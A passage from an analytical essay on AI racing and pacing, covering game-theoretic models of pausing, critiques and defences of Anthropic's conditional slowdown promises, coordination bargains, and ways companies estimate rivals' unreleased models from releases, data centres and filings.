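| 73% | *C* ≥ 0.4 | *C* ≥ 4.3 | *C* ≥ 2.8 |
| 88% | any *C* | *C* ≥ 1.4 | *C* ≥ 3.6 |

If neither country is ahead and *C* is 5, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and race otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this world Trust. If *C* is below 1.6, both race (Preemption). If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

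The bottom row shows the case for slowing down alone. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, a combination called Subversion. The frontrunner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. That much added safety is worth the lower chance of winning, even to a country that cares only about itself.

However, the model assumes a mild pause, in which a country that takes every precaution moves more slowly but can still win. A developer that stopped training altogether would lose its lead much faster. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but the surveys do not measure how much danger racing adds.

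The model also uses the same 15% to set how much speed racing adds. If the figure is 5% instead, racing adds less speed, so a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning pauses once *C* reaches about 0.5. Oddly, this makes the frontrunner readier to stop when the race is less dangerous. The conclusion that self-interest can favour stopping does not depend on this, but the exact thresholds do.

The model also assumes that both countries know the gap between them, which an AI developer does not. Suppose instead that the frontrunner thinks it is equally likely to be level with its rival or far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning. By the model's equations, it should pause against a racing laggard if *C* is at least about 3.1. If it knew that its lead was halfway between those two, *C* would have to be at least 4.3.

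Uncertainty about the lead makes stopping easier to justify here, although it shortened the best slowdown in the worked example. The authors expect the same effect if they add this uncertainty to their model. But a leader certain of the larger lead would need only 1.4, so discovering that it was well ahead would make stopping even easier to justify.

### A company that warns and waits

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

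Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers included AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signers are very unlikely to have all wanted Anthropic to slow down, so their signatures are better evidence of distrust in the company than of support for a slowdown.

The Center for AI Safety objects in particular that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, and that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes from the company's filing for the share sale that Anthropic will not limit its pace on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Companies have to tell investors what could hurt them, so the filing does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. Still,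 the filing is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The damage to a company's credibility depends on the audience. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he did not delay the share sale. Scherer (2026), in *Block the IPO*, reports that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, cited Anthropic's own warnings when he asked it to pause the sale. Investors were not deterred. Slowing down alone would give sceptics better evidence than another essay could, but a company might not need that evidence to raise money.

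In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he is unsure whether it is right to build dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change those circumstances. A company could meet that demand by working hard for a joint slowdown, without slowing down first.

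Anthropic answers that it can influence the industry most when it is at the front. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in which Amodei writes that such pressures are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

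He also lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, adds that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than words. But a company that delays a release can keep using and improving the model in private, so the Mythos delay shows more clearly that Anthropic is willing to lose sales than that it is willing to slow down.

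Amodei admits in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic could pursue it from second or shared first place without speeding up the field as much. He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices, which it wants others to match, are woefully inadequate.

Amodei's story about recruits supports Mowshowitz on the first point, because a company needs a good reputation, but not necessarily the best model, to attract people that way. To justify staying in front, Anthropic would have to show that the influence it would lose by falling to second place matters more than the acceleration it causes by being first. Amodei cites his own experience as evidence of the influence but doesn't estimate the acceleration.

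## The case for slowing down only when rivals disclose their progress and slow down too

In the third answer, the leader promises to slow down if it can see that its rivals are slowing down too. People who take this position therefore usually want disclosure before the slowdown.

A company's promise to slow down if its rivals disclose their progress and slow down too makes sense only if seeing a rival slow down would change what the company does. Whether it would depends on the race, since in some the company would use the rival's slowdown to get ahead.

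### Two games that differ by one number

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing gives a developer a better result whatever its rival does, as in Grace's arms race. In an *assurance game*, each side does best by doing what the other does, as in her game with a 50% chance of destruction. This game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. The numbers below are invented and show one developer's result, and the rival faces the same numbers.

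| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 12 | 4 |

| Assurance game | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 8 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer with proof that its rival has slowed down gets 12 by racing and 10 by slowing down too. Disclosure alone therefore cannot keep the developers from racing, and both get 4 when they could have had 10.

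In the assurance game it can. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. More generally,

required probability = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

The loss is how much worse a developer does by slowing down instead of racing when its rival races (here 4), and the gain is how much better it does by slowing down when its rival slows down too (here 2). If slowing down alone led to a result of −20 instead of 0, the developer would need to be 92% sure that its rival would slow down. At 90%, it would still race, even if it sincerely preferred a joint slowdown. Extra rivals also increase the confidence it needs in each one. If four rivals act independently and any one of them can spoil the slowdown, a developer that needs two-thirds confidence in the whole group has to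 be about 90% sure of each.

An announcement does little to raise *p*. A rival that secretly plans to race gets 8 if the developer slows down and only 4 if it does not, so it also has good reason to announce a slowdown. Evidence that a racing company would find hard to produce is more useful. Suppose the developer initially thinks its rival is equally likely to race or slow down, and an outside check clears 90% of companies that have really slowed down but also 20% of those that are secretly racing. A clean result raises *p* to 82%, which is enough to justify slowing down. If the check clears 60% of secret racers, a clean result raises *p* only to 60%, and the developer should keep racing. The check can therefore be far from perfect and still work, unless a mistake would be very damaging.

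As in Grace's games, a higher chance of disaster makes racing alone less attractive. New evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and so can a law that lowers a racing company's payoff by more than 2 units. Learning how good a rival's models are does not change the game by itself. A single important developer that sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma can stop the rest from slowing down, because they know it will race anyway.

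### Who says they would slow down

In July 2026, Axios called the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, which differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that the others had slowed down.

In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records his answer as "I think so." At a World Economic Forum session that month, he added that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require some coordination. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did so, which also describes an assurance game.

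OpenAI's statements are less clear on this point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June the company argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. Days later Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July Altman described pacing as "in everyone's interest", but mutual restraint is also in everyone's interest in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party still has an incentive to defect.

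By November OpenAI's proposals had become more specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

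OpenAI also made an older conditional promise in its Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) before OpenAI does, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise applies when OpenAI is behind, but it has the same weakness as a leader's promise to slow down. OpenAI would have to know how close the other project was, and that project has reasons to hide it.

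In a comment on the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

None of these statements required the speakers to give anything up, and a company that planned to exploit others' restraint would have made them too. They also come from American companies and Google's London-based AI chief, so they aren't evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

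### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed three steps that might lead rivals to disclose their progress and slow down too, starting with evaluators, then democracies, then authoritarian governments. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, but each provides something the next one needs.

The embedded evaluators would have employee-like access and would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such checks, companies that agreed on a speed would have to trust one another to keep to it. Amodei could commit Anthropic to this step without waiting for rivals because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

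The companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. A legal limit would also help if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because without penalties each would gain by racing ahead even if it trusted the others to slow down.

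China comes last because Amodei thinks it is the hardest case. At Davos in January, when the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that they could work it out. Chip controls are meant to remove from the games the player whose progress nobody can check, so that the others can trust one another.

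By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also welcomed an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, but insisted that export controls should stay. Such a hotline lets the two governments disclose accidents to each other, but it does not reveal how advanced either country's models are.

### A bargain that enforces itself

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if the same players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma above round after round, and each will race for good once it catches the other racing. Compared with cooperating, a cheater gains 2 units a round until the other side notices and loses 6 units a round from then on. If detection takes one round, cheating brings no expected net gain as long as the chance of the race lasting another round is at least 25%. If detection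 takes four rounds, the chance has to be at least 71%. Disclosure helps by exposing cheating sooner, but it comes too late if the cheater can win the whole race before anyone notices.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain of this kind between two states and name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which would end the race. The state that reaches it first gains from then on, and the other loses.

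Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds its knowledge or the laggard resumes research, they return to racing for good. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets useful technology without doing the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is trying out new systems.

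Whether this bargain works can depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one example, a laggard that is a single discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning the race. If the laggard is three or more discoveries behind, the leader refuses because it is too far ahead to need the laggard's restraint. Both accept only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and other settings give a wider acceptable range. At the example's rate of discovery, a gap of two takes about five periods of research to close, but a period could be any length, so the gap has no fixed equivalent in months.

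The effect appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a laggard far behind would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a large gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the bargain or drops out. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents one. A larger penalty for losing the race can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce that penalty from 4 to 1 in their example, the leader prefers to break the bargain whatever the gap, because it no longer has much to fear from a race.

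The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but its lead would then grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may never agree. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. In some other settings, though, only payments work.

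The bargain can hold without any inspection of the laggard. Stafford and Trager find cases where secret research is not worthwhile, for instance because transformative AI is probably many periods away or accidents would do great harm. But if companies in 2026 are close to automating AI research, as the July letter suggests, a short burst of secret work could be enough to win, so a bargain may soon need inspections.

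Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The final text promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Security guarantees also helped keep that number low, and some research finds that civilian assistance makes countries more likely to seek the bomb, so the treaty only partly supports the model.

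Another limitation of the bargain is that only the laggard stops. A leader that wants time for safety work must still choose to use its more secure position to go more carefully. It also has to know how far ahead it is. In the example, a leader that is two discoveries ahead but believes it is three ahead turns down a deal that would suit both sides. Disclosure could correct this mistake.

The limits on chips and distillation that Anthropic wants for China would instead widen the gap and keep knowledge from the country that is behind. Judging by the model, if these limits work too well, the United States may no longer see a need for the agreement that Amodei puts third.

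### A condition that may never come true

Critics call the conditional promise an excuse to continue. When Anthropic made its promise in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked this to its upcoming share sale. Outlook Business also quotes a similar attack by David Sacks. Such a promise makes a company look responsible but requires nothing of it until the condition is met.

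Anthropic's condition is demanding because several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as an extremely complex process of arms control. Anthropic points out that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". An equal slowdown would also suit the leading developer, which Karpf notes was Anthropic in September.

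But the fact that nobody slows down doesn't show that the promises are insincere, because in an assurance game even sincere companies keep going when they can't be confident that the others will stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no company paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

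A better test is whether a company's promise is specific enough for others to tell when it is due. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it specified none of these in its own promise in June. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already given an example of such terms in *Coordinated Pausing*. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

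The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement between the developers, a shared auditor or a law. Felstead points out that the more binding a private agreement is, the greater its legal risk, so companies have both an honest and a self-serving reason to keep their promises vague. The scheme also depends on tests that give clear results, and Anthropic dropped its earlier pause commitment partly because its own tests were often inconclusive.

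A company can also carry out part of its promise before its rivals act. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it was delaying the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic will accept a wait of about two weeks by itself, and another six to eleven weeks if the law binds its rivals too.

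Anthropic is much easier to hold to these figures than to its statement in June. But the longer wait depends on legislators, so OpenAI and Google cannot trigger it by matching the 14 days. An offer to wait 30 days once both of them verifiably did the same would test Marcus's accusation directly, because the rivals could meet the condition themselves and see whether Anthropic kept its word.

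## What public signals reveal about a rival's unreleased models

Until its rivals disclose their progress, a company has to estimate it. Their model releases, data centres, regulatory filings and interviews all offer clues to what they have in private. OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures on their internal models in November and December 2026, which can be used to check how well an outsider could have guessed.

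### Estimating an internal model from a release

A rival's best model is at least as good as its latest release. The rival also had the released model before the release date, because a company needs time to test a finished model and build safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic deployed it, so that model was ready at least two weeks before release. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model for four months. An outsider might therefore assume a delay of one to four months between finishing a model and releasing it.

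During that delay the company keeps working on better models. A capability index gives an idea of how much better. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a rival's internal models improve at that rate, then on the day of a release

internal score = released score + points per year × delay in months ÷ 12

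Suppose OpenAI had used this formula on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI would have estimated Anthropic's best internal model at about 175 if it assumed a one-month delay, and about 179 if it assumed four months.

The starting score is uncertain. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores also change after a release. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. These shifts hardly affect a comparison between the two models, but comparing a new score with an old one could introduce an error of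 three points, which is two and a half months of progress at the usual rate.

### When the pace changes

Assuming the wrong pace of progress can cause a much larger error. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The table shows what the formula gives for Anthropic's best internal model on 9 November at three rates of progress.

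| Delay before release | 14 points a year | 28 points a year | 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 175.2 | 176.3 | 177.5 |
| 2 months | 176.3 | 178.7 | 181.0 |
| 4 months | 178.7 | 183.3 | 188.0 |

OpenAI's estimates would span 3.5 points if it were sure the old rate still held, but almost 13 points, from 175 to 188, if it thought the rate could be anywhere from unchanged to three times as fast.

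Outsiders are also slow to notice a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The internal models in METR's report do not fit that account, and including the latest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Even with these extra models, the estimate depends on how one fits the trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well.

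Forecasters who work on these measurements full time have underestimated progress too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released ten weeks earlier. Few test tasks were long enough to challenge the model, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still getting harder to measure.

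The delay before release may grow as well. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that preparing a model for the public takes a lot of work that doesn't speed up research, such as building interfaces, clearing legal questions and teaching the model to design slides. A company close to automating its research may decide that this work isn't worth the distraction. If the delay and the pace of progress both double, the company's internal models will be four times as far ahead of a newly released model as before.

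### What Anthropic later revealed

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, which included three unreleased models. The scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure. They use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 rather than Epoch's 174, so only the differences between models carry over to Epoch's scale.

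| Month in 2026 | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 |

The November internal model was 6.9 points better than Fable 5.2. It may have arrived after 9 November, so the fairest test is to repeat OpenAI's estimate for 4 December, which adds 25 days of progress. At the old rate, the estimate puts Anthropic's best model 2 to 6 points above Fable 5.2, which is too low. At double the old rate, the range is 4 to 11 points, which includes the true figure but is too wide to be very useful.

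The assumed delay was reasonable. By September Anthropic already had an internal model better than Fable 5.2, so it reached that level perhaps two months before the public had access to a model that good. The error came from the assumed pace of improvement. Anthropic's internal models improved by 10.5 points between August and November, or about 42 points a year. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but an outsider who relied on the long-run average would have missed most of that improvement.

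The gap between internal and released models also varies a lot. In August it was only 1.2 points. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September, and finds an average gap of about 5 points. That is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year, but only about two months at the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from the same chart. dprkay also found two internal models that were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, ahead of public models from the same dates.

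OpenAI disclosed less. It showed that it had a better internal model in November, but Anthropic had no index score for that model. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. So Anthropic's chart, which puts Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, probably overstates Anthropic's lead.

### Data centres and computing power

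Data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and their cooling equipment, and permits often give the size of the generators or the grid connection. An analyst can use these to estimate how much power a site uses, then how many chips it holds, then how much training those chips could do.

For example, a 100-megawatt site that needs 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, has room for 50,000 chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the site can do 10²⁶ calculations in about 58 days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to define frontier models. A one-gigawatt site with the same chips would need less than six days.

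But an image of the roof doesn't show what the chips are doing. They could be training one large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions, and they may belong to an unidentified tenant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power among such uses. Until they do, a rival can see only the upper limit on how much a company has trained. Chip counts also go out of date quickly, since the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

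Some analysts avoid the buildings and work backwards from a model's price. Vladimir Nesov did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models and explains what went wrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He combined the price with guesses about Anthropic's profit margin and how efficiently it uses its chips. This gave him the number of active parameters, the adjustable values that the model uses for each piece of text it produces. He then assumed how many tokens (words or parts of words) Anthropic had used in training for each of those parameters. A common rule of thumb completes the estimate:

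training calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Nesov's original estimate was about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ calculations, in many cases much less. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Together, the two changes cut the estimate by a factor of four, because the number of parameters counts twice: a larger model also gets more tokens.

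The new estimate is still a guess, and Nesov notes that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. But he was not the only one to overestimate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admits that he can't see their figures either.

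Outsiders thus overestimated Anthropic's computing power, while the old trend led them to underestimate its internal models. Both errors come from giving too little weight to better training methods. Kaplan even suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ calculations in any single training run. If so, a rival with one modest data centre could be closer to the frontier than outsiders would guess from its buildings. The total number of chips still matters, because a company needs them for the experiments that lead to better methods.

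### Securities filings

Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors, so their filings are more reliable than most of their other statements. A rival can use the contracts described in a company's filings to estimate how many chips it will have in the next few years. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A rival can learn little from such a figure about the models Anthropic has now, and nothing about how it will divide the chips between training and serving customers.

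A filing can also describe progress directly. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A rival could learn from this that Anthropic expected to speed up, but not whether it already had a model that would cause this. Lawyers would also rather disclose a risk too early than too late, so an alarming filing is weaker evidence than an equally specific reassuring one.

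### System cards and risk reports

Companies usually release a new model with a system card that describes its abilities and safety test results. Some also publish risk reports that cover internal models. A rival can look in these documents for estimates of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz notes that the September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A competitor that treated this minimum as a best guess would have had a figure well below the November estimate of about 1.9.

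System cards describe a model that is about to become public, and by then the company may have a better one. Much of the information also comes from the company. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to questions and its scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text.

Data on how companies use their models suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. He looked at the longest task, in human working time, that AI could complete at least 80% of the time. The forecast length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so a rival could guess an internal model's score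 correctly and still greatly overestimate how much research the model can do alone.

### Research results from unnamed models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced results from models that nobody outside the companies could use. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof was produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

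A proof is unusually good evidence because anyone with the training can check it, and a company can't produce one by exaggerating. It shows that the company had a system capable of that result by the time of the announcement. Hundreds of solved problems are better evidence than one, since they can't all be luck.

Rivals still don't know how many attempts failed, how much computing power the successful ones took or how much the mathematicians helped. Mathematical ability also doesn't translate directly into the ability to speed up AI research. Companies choose which results to announce, but an accident can expose abilities they would have preferred to keep quiet. Mills attributes the Hugging Face attack in July, for example, to unreleased models.

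### Executives' remarks

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs its programming tool Codex, wrote that the model had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months. This supports the idea that internal models matter for competition, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI was six months ahead of its rivals, since a product can arrive six months early if programming was all that was delaying it. The remark also came after the release, too late to help a rival judge what OpenAI had in private.

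Outsiders often dismiss such talk as marketing. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI expressed a more careful doubt in an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. He did not think OpenAI or Anthropic staff were seeing anything specific that justified much greater alarm, though he could not be sure. He suggested that early warning signs might appear in measures the companies keep private, such as how much computing power a new training method saves.

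Six weeks later, METR's report gave considerable support to the insiders' remarks, at least about the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An outsider who dismissed the remarks as self-serving would have made a worse estimate than one who believed them. But this is only one case, and executives at a company that is raising money will sound confident whether or not they have a strong unreleased model.

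Google DeepMind has made conflicting public statements about what is driving its AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes an October report in which the company found no significant speed-up in that progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

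Both statements could be true. Google released several models between the two, and its progress may have sped up. AI could also be contributing a lot without raising the overall rate, if other sources of improvement are shrinking. Or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely than the report did. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it gives figures, but it can't show what happened in November. With a three-month delay, a rival that trusted the report would add 3.5 points to Google's latest score, and one that took the interview to mean that the pace had doubled would add 7.

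### How far behind China and open-weight models are

Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, which makes them easy to test. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

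In cybersecurity the gap was twice as large. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different skills and different models. Epoch published the cybersecurity figure in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka measures Kimi's gap by counting the days since a closed model first matched its score, which happened when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The gap therefore grew from 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November to 93 days a month later. Each new open-weight release can shorten it again.

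The choice of benchmark can similarly change how far behind followers appear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with a single set of tests, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Followers seem to have caught up on an old test that nearly every model passes, but look far behind on a new test that only the best models can handle.

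The same data can give two estimates of a lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and puts the gap at 4.4 months. That is how long closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months, took to gain that advantage. Open models double their task length every 3.9 months, so at that pace they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. The second number is the better measure of a lead because it estimates how long the leader has before a rival catches up.

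All these figures compare released models. To estimate the lead between internal ones, a leader would have to add its own delay before release and subtract its rival's:

internal lead = public gap + leader's delay − rival's delay

If Kimi K3.1 Pro is China's best released model, the public gap is about three months. With a release delay of two months at Anthropic and zero to two months at Moonshot, the internal lead would be three to five months. That is less than the six to nine months that Sacks claimed for the United States in June.

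America's share of AI chips suggests a much larger lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Some Chinese developers may make up for this by renting chips abroad or distilling American models. And if a frontier model can take less than 10²⁶ calculations, as Anthropic's disclosure indicates, a tenth of the world's chips is more than enough to train one, though it allows far fewer of the experiments that lead to the next one. China could therefore be only a few months behind now but still have trouble keeping up with next year's models.

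## What companies learn about each other through people, suppliers and theft

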